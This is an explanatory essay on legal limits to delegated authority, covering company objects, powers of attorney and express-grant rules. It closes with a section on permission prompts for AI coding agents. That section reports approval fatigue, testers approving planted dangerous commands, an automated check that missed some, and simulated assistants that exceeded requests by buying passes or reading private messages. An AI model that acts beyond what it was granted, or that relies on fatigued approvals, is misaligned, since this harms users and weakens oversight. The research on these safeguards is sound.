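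Under section 31 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, a company's objects are unlimited unless its articles, the rules for running it, specifically restrict them. Reed Smith's *Remember the memorandum avoiding pitfalls with objects* (2017) says this clarified the position for companies formed in October 2009 or later but left some doubt about how to read the objects of older companies. That doubt now matters mainly inside the company, because under section 39 nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that the company lacked capacity under its constitution.

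Section 40 protects anyone who deals with the company in good faith by treating the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limit in its constitution.

Suppose a furniture company's articles forbid its directors to borrow more than £500,000 without a shareholder vote, and they borrow £900,000 from a bank without holding one. The bank had no duty to ask about limits, and a court will presume that it acted in good faith. Even if the bank's manager knew about the limit from reading the articles, that alone would not show bad faith. The company therefore has to repay the full £900,000.

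Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a shareholder who hears about the loan before the company is legally committed to it can ask a court to stop it. The Act also keeps the directors liable to the company for exceeding their powers. But if the money is gone and the directors can't pay, the shareholders bear the loss.

Section 41 removes this protection from insiders. If the lender is one of the directors or a director's wife, the company can cancel the loan. Either way, the lender and any director who authorized the loan must hand over their gains to the company and compensate it for its losses. The wife can escape that liability by showing that she didn't know the directors were exceeding their powers. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* call people in her position "insiders." They are treated differently because they can usually find out what the directors are allowed to do much more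 easily than a bank can.

These sections also give less protection to outsiders who deal with charities. Someone who knows that a company is a charity can rely on them only if he gave full value and didn't know that the act was beyond the charity's or its directors' powers. For example, a man who accepts a gift of land from an animal shelter he knows is a charity can't rely on them, because he gave nothing for the land, but a buyer who paid the full price and didn't know of any limit on those powers can.

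American law is similar. Under section 3.04 of the Model Business Corporation Act, neither side can normally escape a contract by arguing that the company lacked the power to make it. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the act, and the company can sue the directors or officers responsible. In Ireland, a company can also register particular people as able to bind it. Under section 40 of the *Companies Act 2014*, a registered person can exercise any of the company's powers, generally regardless of what its constitution says, so an outsider can check the register for that person's name instead of reading the constitution.

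### What outsiders may assume about internal approvals

Long before these statutes, the courts protected outsiders from failures in a company's internal procedures, through what lawyers call the indoor management rule. In *Royal British Bank v. Turquand* (1856), a company's registered deed let its directors borrow money if the shareholders had passed a resolution. The directors borrowed from the bank without a proper resolution. The bank could still enforce the debt, because it could read the deed but had no way of knowing what had happened at the company's meetings.

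For more than a century, an outsider's rights depended on how a company had written its limits. If the deed had banned borrowing, the bank would have lost, because the law treated the bank as having read the ban. Because the deed allowed borrowing with shareholders' approval, the bank could assume that they had approved.

Insiders usually can't assume that a company has followed its internal procedures. In *Howard v. Patent Ivory Manufacturing Co.* (1888), the directors could borrow up to £1,000 for the company without shareholder approval, but they lent it £3,500 of their own money without getting that approval. The court let them enforce their security for only £1,000, because they knew that no meeting had approved the rest.

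An outsider can also lose the protection if he has notice that something is wrong. A lender should ask questions if, for example, a director wants the company's loan paid into his own bank account.

In *Rolled Steel Products v. British Steel Corporation* (1985), Rolled Steel had guaranteed another firm's debts to a steelmaker. One of Rolled Steel's directors, Shenkman, had an interest in that firm and had already guaranteed part of what it owed. Under Rolled Steel's articles, the board's approval was valid only if he declared this interest, and he hadn't. The steelmaker's lawyers had drafted the minutes of the board meeting, which mentioned no declaration. The Court of Appeal held that the steelmaker could not assume the board's approval was valid when its own lawyers had helped prepare the documents, so the guarantee was unenforceable.

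However, the court was careful not to call the guarantee ultra vires, because the company had the capacity to give guarantees and the directors had merely misused their power. The distinction mattered because an ultra vires act was void even against an innocent outsider, whereas an abuse of power affected only an outsider who had notice of it. The shareholders could also have unanimously ratified the abuse.

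### Councils that bet on interest rates

Public bodies still face a version of the *Ashbury* rule. In the 1980s many British local councils made interest rate swaps with banks. Suppose a bank agrees to pay a council 10 percent a year on £10 million for five years, and the council agrees to pay the bank whatever the market rate turns out to be. The £10 million is used only to calculate the payments, and nobody lends it. If the market rate is 9 percent, the council gains £100,000 a year. If it is 14 percent, the council loses £400,000 a year.

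Local councils seemed to banks the perfect borrowers because, in theory, they couldn't go bankrupt, according to Euromoney's *When even judges don't understand the law*. But an auditor challenged one council's swaps, and in January 1991 the House of Lords held in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council* that councils had no power to make swaps of any kind.

The banks had argued that at least some swaps helped a council manage the interest on its existing debts and were therefore incidental to borrowing. Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)* explains that this failed because an implied power to make swaps was inconsistent with Parliament's detailed rules for council borrowing. It also didn't help Hammersmith that many other councils were making swaps, although a mine manager's incidental powers had depended partly on what other mine managers did.

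Suppose the market rate in the example above had stayed at 14 percent for two years before the decision. The council could reclaim the £800,000 it had paid, and the bank would lose the £1.2 million it could have expected over the next three years. If the bank had protected itself by making the opposite swap with an insurance company, it would still owe the insurer £400,000 a year. If rates had fallen instead, the bank could have reclaimed what it had paid the council, but with only simple interest.

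More than 200 lawsuits followed *Hazell*, and by one estimate the banks wrote off £600 million. In a later judgment excerpted by Trans-Lex, one of the Lords wrote that the decision had caused "grave concern" among banks that had dealt with councils in good faith.

The best defense of the result is that local residents would otherwise have borne the losses. A shareholder who dislikes the risks a company takes can sell his shares, but a resident of Hammersmith had to pay her local taxes and had never agreed to speculate on interest rates. The banks also had lawyers who could read the statute. These reasons are decent, but they apply less well to a small foreign bank that had no reason to doubt what every other bank in London was doing.

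The law protected ordinary loans to councils, but not swaps. On the day of the decision, a minister told Parliament that a lender to a council did not have to ask whether the council had power to borrow and was entitled to repayment (*HL Deb 24 January 1991 vol 525 c16WA*, 1991). A bank could therefore lend Hammersmith £10 million without checking its powers, yet lose everything it expected from a swap with the same council. Parliament presumably protected lenders because councils needed to borrow cheaply, and lenders who had to investigate each council's powers would have charged more.

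Banks have since found that a carefully drafted contract can sometimes give them protection that the general law denies. Vestia, a Dutch housing association, made derivative deals with Credit Suisse, which ended them and claimed about €83 million. In 2014 an English judge found that some of the deals were speculative and beyond Vestia's powers. But Vestia had promised in a separate, valid agreement that it had the power to make such deals, and the judge held it to that promise. He acknowledged that a body isn't supposed to gain powers merely by claiming to have them, but reasoned that it could still validly promise not to use the agreement for deals it had no power to make.

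### Why banks refuse powers of attorney

A principal with dementia resembles the residents of Hammersmith because she can't control her agent. But she also needs outsiders to deal with him, like a council that needs a loan. If her bank won't accept his power of attorney, he can't pay for her nursing home.

In the survey that preceded the uniform act, four in five respondents had at least occasional trouble getting powers of attorney accepted. That doesn't show what share of powers banks refused, since a lawyer who had seen two refusals in twenty years could have answered "occasionally." Whitton also reports that 74 percent of respondents wanted legal remedies or penalties for unreasonable refusals. Lawyers told her that if the principal was still competent, they found it quicker and cheaper to have the principal sign the bank's own form. If the principal was no longer competent, they generally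 found seeking a guardianship more practical than suing the bank, which defeats much of the purpose of a durable power.

Banks had some reason to be cautious. In *Estate of Davis v. Citicorp Savings* (1994), a nephew used a forged power of attorney to withdraw all of his aunt's assets. An Illinois statute protected people who relied on an agency in good faith, but the court made the bank bear the loss because a forged document created no agency to rely on. Illinois later rewrote the statute to protect people who relied on a document that purported to create an agency.

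Section 119 of the uniform act also protects a bank in that position. If the power of attorney appears to carry a notary's acknowledgment, a bank that accepts it in good faith can treat the signature as genuine and the agent as acting within his authority, unless it actually knows otherwise. NCCUSL recognizes that this puts the risk of an invalid document on the principal, and justifies it as a way to get powers of attorney accepted. The bank may also ask the agent to certify facts under penalty of perjury, or request a lawyer's opinion on a legal question if it explains why in writing.

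Section 120 penalizes refusal. A bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for more information, and five more to accept after receiving it. It can't insist on its own form. If it refuses without a valid reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the other side's reasonable legal fees. States can choose to apply these penalties only when the principal used the official statutory form. Before the uniform act, Alaska already had a $1,000 penalty, and Indiana let the victim of an unreasonable refusal recover triple damages.

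A bank may still refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or that the agent lacks authority for the transaction. It may also refuse if it reports a good-faith suspicion of abuse to the local adult protection office, or knows that someone else has. Whitton thinks refusal over suspected abuse may be the only effective way to stop an agent who is misusing valid authority, because a bank employee may be the only outsider who sees what the agent is doing.

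The actual-knowledge test is fairly favorable to banks. In *Houck v. Feller Living Trust* (2003), an Oregon court held that an agent's self-dealing should have prompted a bank to ask whether he was acting within his authority. Under section 119, a bank that missed a warning sign could argue that it had no actual knowledge. For a business, the test depends on what the employee handling the transaction knew, so a bank may be protected even if another employee knew that the agent was stealing.

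### What the list still does

An express-grant rule would be of little use if outsiders could always ignore it. Suppose the absent owner's friend holds a notarized power to do "all acts," which does not cover gifts. He withdraws $40,000 from her bank and gives it to her nephew. The bank is almost certainly not liable to the owner, since general authority includes withdrawals and the bank has no duty to ask where the money goes.

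The nephew is in a weaker position because he gave nothing for the money. Section 119 protects people who accept a power of attorney and rely on it, and it would be a stretch to apply it to a nephew who only received a check. The owner can probably recover the $40,000 from him if he still has it, for the same basic reason that Mrs. von Wedel lost her case. A rule about gifts therefore remains largely effective even when the law protects banks, since the recipient of a gift has rarely paid for it.

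The owner can also sue the friend, but she can recover only as much as he is able to pay. Under section 117, an agent who violates the act must restore her property to the value it would have had without the violation and repay any legal fees he took from it.

The list is most useful when an outsider has to read the document before acting. A life insurance company has to do this if the friend asks it to make his own daughter the beneficiary of the owner's policy. If the employee who handles the request sees that the document doesn't mention beneficiaries, and knows that the law requires it to, she has actual knowledge that he is exceeding his authority. Section 119 then no longer protects the company if it makes the change, and section 120 doesn't penalize it for refusing. Without the list, she would have to guess whether "all acts" included this one, and the company might pay legal fees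 if she refused without a good-faith doubt.

This depends on whether she knows the rule. An employee who has never heard of the list may see the words "all acts" in the same document and make the change in good faith. Under the wording of section 119, the company could then claim protection even if its lawyers knew the rule. That gives the company little reason to train its staff, although the risk that relatives will sue over mistaken changes may give it more.

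The insurance company can also go to court itself, because section 116 lets anyone asked to accept a power of attorney petition a judge to interpret it. This would make sense for a $2 million policy but not for a $40,000 withdrawal.

The uniform act's list therefore affects outsiders more than limits in a company's articles do under British law. The difference is reasonable, because shareholders can usually replace directors who ignore the articles, while a principal with dementia can't replace her agent. If section 119 copied the British rule that knowing about a limit isn't enough to show bad faith, the insurance company could notice that the document didn't mention beneficiaries, change the beneficiary anyway and still claim protection.

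## Whether the rule reads the principal's words or protects the principal

An insurance employee who won't change a beneficiary because the power of attorney authorizes "all acts" but doesn't mention beneficiary changes could defend her refusal in two ways. She could say that people who sign such a document don't mean to let an agent decide who gets their life insurance. Or she could accept that the words cover the change, but say that a change so dangerous needs the owner's specific decision.

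On the interpretive view, an express-grant rule is a good guess about what the principal meant. People who write "manage my affairs" are usually thinking of bills and repairs, so a court that excludes gifts is reading the phrase correctly. On the protective view, the court requires express words even if the general words are broad enough to cover the act, because it wants the principal to consider whether to grant the power before her agent can use it.

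The two views usually lead to the same result, and courts often rely on both, as the Maryland court did in *King v. Bankerd*.

The views differ when good evidence shows that the principal meant to allow the act. A court that only wants to work out what she meant should consider that evidence, whatever its source, but a court that wants principals to decide explicitly has a reason to ignore it, because people who can rely on later evidence have less need to put their permission in writing.

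### Penalty defaults

A default rule applies unless the parties choose something else. Most default rules are meant to match what the parties would probably have chosen, but a "penalty default" is made unfavorable to one party to prompt her to speak up.

Suppose a moving company owes only $100 for a lost box unless the customer declares that it is worth more. A customer with a $20,000 violin would not choose that limit, so she has a reason to mention the violin. The movers can then pack it carefully or charge her more. Without the limit, she might keep quiet, and they might treat the violin like any other box.

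An express-grant rule can work much the same way. A principal who wants her agent to make gifts has to say so, and her bank and relatives then don't have to guess. She also has to think about gifts, which may lead her to set a limit or change her mind.

Requiring an express grant can be worthwhile even if most principals would want to allow the act. Suppose 100 people sign general powers of attorney. Seventy of them would want the agent to be able to sell their house, and thirty would not. If general words exclude sales, each of the seventy must spend $5,000 to get a court's permission, for a total of $350,000. If general words include sales, each of the thirty loses $50,000 on a sale they never wanted, for a total of $1.5 million. A court trying to limit the damage would therefore exclude sales, even though including them would match what most of the signers meant.

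Whichever rule the court chose, it would do half as much harm if half of the people it disadvantaged knew about it and wrote down what they wanted. If all of them did, the choice of rule would hardly matter.

That is also the main weakness of penalty defaults, which can only influence someone who knows about them. An owner who writes "all acts" on a form at home doesn't know that she has left out gifts, so the rule takes away an authority she may have meant to give without making her think about what she wants or tell anyone. The rule works better if it also puts pressure on someone who deals with these documents regularly, such as a lawyer, a bank or a nursing home.

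### Two nursing-home residents in Kentucky

Joe Wellner and Olive Clark lived in a Kentucky nursing home run by Kindred. Joe's wife, Beverly, and Olive's daughter, Janis, each held a power of attorney, and each signed an agreement to send any future claims against the home to arbitration. After Joe and Olive died, their families sued Kindred over their care, and Kindred relied on the agreements.

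Kentucky's highest court had already warned in *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises* (2012) that an agent's authority to give up the principal's access to the courts and to a jury "is not to be inferred lightly." In *Extendicare Homes v. Whisman* (2015), which decided the Wellner and Clark cases together with a third, the court turned this warning into a rule that an agent could not agree to arbitrate future disputes unless the power of attorney clearly allowed it.

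Olive Clark's power of attorney let her daughter handle "all matters affecting me and/or my estate in any possible way." The court thought these words were broad enough to cover the arbitration agreement. Venters (2017), writing for the same court in *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Beverly Wellner*, later explained that only the clear-statement rule had stopped Kindred from enforcing the agreement. So nobody can defend the 2015 ruling on Clark as a better reading of her words, because the court applied the rule after deciding what they meant.

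Clark's document also let her daughter do everything that Clark might do if present, which is almost exactly what Carl von Wedel had written in 1939. The Third Circuit read his words as covering only ordinary business, while the Kentucky court read hers as covering nearly everything. Two courts trying to work out what a principal meant can therefore disagree about nearly identical wording. A rule requiring express words would at least make the answer more predictable.

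In May 2017, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Kentucky's rule in *Kindred Nursing Ctrs. Ltd. P'ship v. Clark*. The Federal Arbitration Act requires states to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts, and the Court held that Kentucky had singled them out. The Kentucky judges had said their rule protected fundamental constitutional rights. But people give up the right to a jury when they agree to arbitrate, and the Court called the rule "too tailor-made to arbitration agreements" to survive, as quoted in Disputing's *SCOTUS Overturns Kentucky Supreme Court in Nursing Home Arbitration Case*.

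Under the decision, a state can still protect principals by, for example, requiring express words for gifts, because that doesn't discriminate against arbitration. Requiring express words for arbitration is harder to defend. Louisiana's code does this, but it also requires them for gifts, loans, settlements and several other acts, so its defenders could argue that it doesn't single arbitration out. Opponents would reply that the code still makes arbitration harder to agree to than most contracts.

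The Supreme Court (Kagan, 2017) told the Kentucky court to enforce the agreement signed for Clark. The Kentucky court had also found that Joe Wellner's power of attorney wasn't broad enough to cover arbitration, so the Supreme Court sent his case back to determine whether the forbidden rule had influenced that finding.

The Kentucky court replied, by four votes to three, that it had not. Wellner's document let his wife collect and sue for what people owed him, and make contracts "in relation to both real and personal property." Venters reasoned that she had signed the arbitration agreement while admitting her husband to the home, when he had no claim to pursue, so the agreement affected only his constitutional rights, which are not property. If he had already had a claim, she could have agreed to arbitrate it without an express grant of that power.

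Justice Hughes pointed out in her dissent that an arbitration agreement has no purpose unless someone has a claim, and that Kentucky law treats a personal injury claim as property. She seems to have the better argument, because on the majority's view Beverly Wellner could have agreed to arbitration the day after a nurse injured her husband but not the day before.

Protecting the principal is a decent reason for that distinction. After an injury, she could have asked a lawyer what the claim was worth and whether arbitration would help. On the day he moved in, she was probably thinking about his room and his medicines. But the majority couldn't use this reason, because it had to show that it was only interpreting the document. Judges who may not openly require express words can still read general words narrowly, and outsiders can't easily tell why.

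Oddly, Kindred could in the end enforce the agreement signed for Clark but not the one signed for Wellner, largely because Clark's power of attorney was vaguer.

Kentucky's original rule had one advantage as a penalty default, because a nursing home that regularly uses arbitration agreements would soon learn about the rule and could ask residents who were still competent to sign for themselves. Residents who had already lost capacity could no longer add the missing words to a power of attorney, so the rule would have kept them out of arbitration altogether. That may not have harmed them much, since signing Kindred's agreement was optional.

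### The babysitter

Justice Barrett's example of the babysitter with the credit card illustrates the interpretive view. Barrett (2023) accepted that the amusement-park trip might follow the parent's instruction "in a literal sense," but doubted that it reflected a reasonable understanding of what the parent wanted.

She also rejected the protective view. She argued that people expect clearer permission for the trip because the parent is in charge and would normally make such an important decision herself, not because they want to force the parent to "think hard" before giving a babysitter so much freedom. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip would seem different because the parents share authority.

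Barrett cared about what the parent meant, so she did not insist on express words. She was also wary of rules that make a court choose a worse reading of a text because it serves some other value. Kentucky's ruling on the Clark power of attorney plainly adopted such a rule.

According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, Barrett's view rests on an empirical claim that people don't give their agents high-stakes powers without saying so clearly. If the post is right, a survey can help test her view.

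In *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2023) asked ordinary Americans whether the trip in the babysitter example followed the parent's instruction and, separately, how reasonable it was. About 92 percent thought it followed the instruction, but its reasonableness rating was only 4.7 on a seven-point scale.

The 92 percent figure is evidence against the view that the parent's words obviously exclude the trip. It is less damaging to Barrett's argument, since she had conceded that the trip might be literally consistent with the words. The reasonableness rating is closer to the test in agency law. At 4.7, it is only slightly above the midpoint of 4, but it doesn't suggest that people find the trip clearly unreasonable, as Barrett expected they would.

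Survey respondents who called a trip reasonable could have meant that it was a sensible way to entertain children, or that the babysitter could reasonably believe she had permission. They may also be more relaxed about a hypothetical parent's credit card than about their own. And a court can't infer from their views about rollercoasters whether "manage my affairs" includes giving a nephew $50,000. A more useful survey for that question would show people a power of attorney and ask which acts they thought they were allowing.

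### Cutlers, shares and liquor licenses

In *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a statute letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. Justice Gorsuch agreed, and argued that courts had long required clear words before letting anyone use an extraordinary power on someone else's behalf. He presented this private-law rule as protecting the principal.

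One of his oldest examples is *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786). Parliament had given the Company of Cutlers, a corporation of knife makers, broad authority to regulate its members. The company made a bylaw that let its officials search members' workshops for badly made cutlery. They seized some forks, and the owner sued. Lord Mansfield held that a power to make people forfeit their property was extraordinary, so Parliament had to grant it expressly. A New York court followed *Kirk* in 1837, in a case where the Long Island Railroad had declared 2,700 of its shares forfeited without express authority in its charter.

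In *Ex parte Burnett* (1857), the town of Cahaba, Alabama, had express authority to license the sale of liquor. It charged $1,000 for a license and imprisoned James Burnett, who hadn't paid his fine for selling without one. The court sided with Burnett because a fee that high effectively banned liquor, which the town had no express power to do.

Gorsuch found a similar rule in agency law. In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), a document authorized an agent to do whatever his principal might do in person. The agent accepted certain debts on the principal's behalf, and the court held that he had no power to do so because the document didn't expressly mention it. In *Palmer v. Hatch* (1870), an agent authorized to sell casks of whiskey had no authority to promise the buyer that nobody would later seize them.

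Gorsuch thought the courts were being "pro-principal." Nobody can foresee everything, so principals sometimes use broad language that their agents may exploit for their own benefit.

But not all the cases support that explanation. *Palmer* is easy to defend as interpretation, since someone who asks an agent to sell whiskey probably isn't thinking of such a promise. The court in *Hawtayne v. Bourne*, which Gorsuch also cites, looked at how people usually run mines. *Attwood* is better evidence for him, because the general words there were about as broad as possible.

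The corporate cases fit his explanation least well. In *Kirk*, Parliament was in the principal's position, but the owner of the forks benefited. In the other two cases, the winners were shareholders and a liquor seller. Those courts seem to have been protecting people from a body that had power over them. That is a good reason to require express words, but it has little to do with a power of attorney, where the agent's main victim is likely to be the principal.

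Natelson also objects that when the court decided *Kirk*, corporations had no incidental authority, because courts read grants from the sovereign in the sovereign's favor. On that view, the cutlers would have needed express words even for a minor power, so the case doesn't show that courts treated extraordinary powers differently. This weakens the case considerably, but perhaps not completely. According to Gorsuch, Mansfield contrasted the forfeiture power with the powers that chartered corporations had by default, which suggests that they had some powers that weren't expressly granted.

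Gorsuch also thought the babysitter story supported his view. Children have fun on rollercoasters, so the trip fits the parent's words. He thought people object to the trip because they expect anyone who uses delegated power to get clear permission for something extraordinary. He noted that the objection may disappear if the other parent takes the children, and that it would be less obvious in a community that raises children together. Barrett, who had also used the example of the other parent, treats the relationship as part of the context that gives the words their meaning, while Gorsuch treats it as a norm from outside the words.

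The disagreement matters most when the evidence is indirect. Gorsuch does not require particular words, and he thought "tax on imported goods" would have done as well as "tariff." If the absent owner had written "help my nephew with money when he needs it," that would probably satisfy him, even without the word "gift." If she had written only "manage my affairs" but had paid the nephew's rent for years, her friend would have a reasonable argument under Barrett's approach but probably not under Gorsuch's.

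Gorsuch's strongest argument for requiring clear words concerns principals who can't correct a mistake. He wrote that a private principal can usually withdraw an agent's authority, but that Congress may be unable to take a power back because the president can veto the attempt. A woman with advanced dementia may likewise be unable to withdraw her agent's authority. The argument is much weaker for an owner who is abroad but can be reached by phone.

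In her reply, Barrett accepted that old corporate cases like these could be evidence of a legal convention that affects what a statute naturally means. A similar convention could develop for powers of attorney. Once lawyers know that "all acts" excludes gifts, a lawyer who writes "all acts" and adds nothing has probably decided to exclude them. A rule that began as protection then becomes an accurate guide to what lawyer-drafted documents mean, though it remains a poor guide to the meaning of a form that someone filled in alone.

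### Which acts each view would put on a list

The two views would produce different lists of acts that need express words.

| Act | If the aim is to read the principal correctly | If the aim is to protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Giving away a large sum | List it, because few people mean this by "manage my affairs" | List it, because she gets nothing back |
| A $50 birthday present | Leave it off, because many families give them | Leave it off, because the loss is small |
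| Changing a life insurance beneficiary | List it, because most people want to choose for themselves | List it, because nobody may notice until she dies |
| Selling her home | Depends on whether she expects to live there again | List it, at least while she can still be asked |
| Trading commodity futures | List it for most households but not for a grain dealer | List it, because she could lose everything |
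| Agreeing to arbitrate future claims | Leave it off for a business that signs such terms every week | List it, because she gives up a trial before she knows what her claim is |

Many entries in the middle column depend on who the principal is and would have to change as customs changed. The interpretive view therefore fits an open standard better than a fixed list, except for acts like large gifts, where most principals probably want the same thing. Even for those acts, a court that followed this view would let an agent prove that his principal was unusual.

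A fixed list fits the protective view better than the view that the rule reads the principal's words, because a principal can respond to a list when she signs. The uniform act's drafters gave a mainly protective reason for their list but didn't apply it consistently, since the list covers a $50 gift but not futures trading.

The protective view also makes it hard to decide which powers should require an express grant. An agent can do serious harm with almost any power, including the power to pay bills, but each power added to the list hurts people who meant to allow the act and didn't know they had to mention it. The right length for the list therefore depends partly on whether anyone can supply the missing authority later. A long list does less harm in Michigan, where a judge can do so, than in a state where the family's only alternative is guardianship.

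## Whether blanket grants defeat express-grant requirements

A list of acts that need express words gives lawyers a reason to write one paragraph that grants them all. Suppose the absent owner's lawyer has a standard power of attorney that authorizes gifts, beneficiary changes and everything else on the uniform act's list. The owner signs it without thinking about any of these dangerous powers, and her friend now has them all. British company lawyers used similarly broad drafting to make limits on a company's objects nearly meaningless.

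A sceptic would say that the express-grant requirement adds a signature and protects nobody. It may even leave the owner worse off. A friend who gave away her money can point to her signature on the standard form, whereas if her letter said only "manage my affairs," he would have to argue that those words covered gifts.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that naming an act at least gives a principal a chance to notice it. She might read "My agent may make gifts" and ask which gifts, but "all acts" gives her nothing in particular to ask about. The agent also owes her fiduciary duties, so a power to make gifts doesn't make every gift proper.

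The argument from duties is weaker because the document that grants the powers can also relax the duties. NCCUSL explains that section 115 of the uniform act lets a principal excuse her agent from liability unless he acts dishonestly, with an improper motive, or with reckless indifference to her interests or the purposes of the document. A standard form could therefore give the friend every listed power and also excuse him for using them carelessly.

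### Sweeping clauses and complete lists

Courts have disagreed about whether broad wording that never mentions gifts can authorize them. In *Von Wedel v. McGrath*, the Third Circuit held that "any and all acts" was not enough. The court in *Estate of Pruitt v. Commissioner* inferred a power to make gifts, largely because, unlike the Third Circuit, it was willing to look beyond the document.

In states that have adopted the uniform act, a grant of authority to do "all acts" never includes the powers that the act says must be granted expressly. But a lawyer who wants the agent to have every power can list each one, and a court would have little reason to read "my agent may make gifts" as excluding gifts. The sceptic's case therefore depends on how carefully people grant the powers that the document names.

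### Initials on the uniform act's form

The uniform act includes an optional form that makes a blanket grant slightly harder. The principal can grant all thirteen general subjects, such as real property, banks and taxes, by initialing one line marked "All Preceding Subjects." The eight dangerous acts come under a separate heading, and she has to initial each one she wants to allow. A warning above them states that these powers could significantly reduce her property or change who gets it when she dies. According to NCCUSL, the separate initials should emphasize how serious these powers are and make her less likely to grant one by accident.

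This probably helps people who read the form themselves, but it does much less for people who initial wherever their lawyer has marked.

The form still gives some protection to a principal who initials everything without reading it. Her initials beside "Make a gift" allow only gifts within the annual cap, and an agent who isn't her spouse, ancestor or descendant still can't use her property to benefit himself. She or her lawyer can remove either limit only by writing in the space for special instructions. She can also use that space to narrow a power, for example by allowing gifts only for her nephew's tuition.

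However, a lawyer can skip the form and write a document that grants all eight powers in one sentence without any warning, because the act requires express words but not initials.

There appear to be no published figures on how often people initial all eight lines, or on how many of the standard documents lawyers use grant the listed powers by default. Whitton found no national system for tracking abuse of powers of attorney, so data on the resulting harm are also poor.

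Lawyers probably have some reason to draft grants that are too broad. If a client develops dementia and her agent can't make a gift that would help her qualify for Medicaid, her family may blame the lawyer who left the power out. If the agent has the power and abuses it, they will mostly blame the agent.

### New York's gifts rider

New York tried a much stricter rule. From September 2009, a principal who used the state's standard power of attorney had to sign a separate "statutory gifts rider" if she wanted her agent to give away more than $500 a year. She had to sign both documents at the same time. Both needed a notary, and the rider also needed two witnesses. Justia's *Certain Gift Transactions; Formal Requirements; Statutory Form* (2020) shows that a privately drafted document also had to meet special signing requirements before it could authorize larger gifts, so a lawyer couldn't avoid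 the formalities by writing his own form.

The legislature abolished the rider in a law that took effect in June 2021. The sponsor's memo, published with New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3923A* (2020), says that the rider was meant to make principals more aware of the dangers of gifts. According to the memo, an "overwhelming number" of practitioners and their clients had found that it didn't. The forms confused principals, who routinely signed them incorrectly. If nobody noticed a mistake until the principal had lost capacity, she could no longer correct it.

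Mondaq's *Changes to New York Power of Attorney Law Should Simplify Form* reports that some lawyers spent longer explaining a client's power of attorney than the client's will. The form could have more than twenty places to initial. A bank might refuse even a valid form, because many had gone back to accepting only their own forms. Duane Morris' *Welcome Changes to New York's Power of Attorney, Statutory Gifts Rider Laws* (2021) points out that an institution faced no penalty for refusing a valid document but could be liable for accepting an invalid one.

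This is good evidence that people trying to use a strict form can fail, but much weaker evidence that the rider failed to prevent theft. The memo gives no figures on abuse before or after 2009 and no count of rejected documents. It relies on the experience of lawyers, who saw the botched forms but would rarely have heard about a dishonest relative who gave up because he had no rider.

The exact wording that New York required in a power of attorney was also a problem. In *Beman v. Siena College* (2015), a court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit in which the agent had signed the complaint under a document subject to that rule. The 2021 law relaxed the wording requirement and let courts award damages for unreasonable refusals. If banks now accept more documents, those changes may explain more of the increase than the end of the rider does.

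New York still requires express words for large gifts. The agent can now give away up to $5,000 a year by default, and the principal can authorize more in a section of the form headed "Modifications." The principal no longer has to sign anything extra to authorize larger gifts, so the legislature has removed the step that drew attention to them. But it kept much of the ceremony, and the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn notes that the form itself now needs two witnesses. Even a woman who only wants her son to pay her bills must therefore find two witnesses.

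### Permission prompts for AI agents

A principal usually signs a power of attorney once, but someone who uses an AI agent may have to give permission dozens of times a day. There is therefore much more evidence about how carefully people give permission to AI agents.

Much of that evidence concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, which can change files and run commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asked the user for permission before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

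Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they think more about what the agent should do next than about whether it may run one command.

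Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and during each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

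These testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaced most prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline during a session is hard to explain without fatigue or habit.

People describe themselves as more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

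Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which is close to signing a form that grants everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Prompts that didn't explain what the user was approving contributed to 31, including some of the same reports. For example, an agent might ask to run a program called "setup.py," which looks routine but could contain any instructions. Reading that prompt carefully wouldn't help much, because the user would have to open the program and understand it to know what they were approving.

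### Remedies for habitual consent

One remedy is to ask for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 76.6 percent of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

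But someone or something has to decide which prompts to drop. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but it let 116 through. Some researchers would instead predict what each user wants. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people make permission decisions in order to help automate them. But a system that learns from a tired user's clicks may record approvals she gave out of fatigue as her preferences. Asking less often also isn't enough, because even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

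Separate consent for each kind of act is closer to what the power-of-attorney form does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this kind of consent on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The third group first chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

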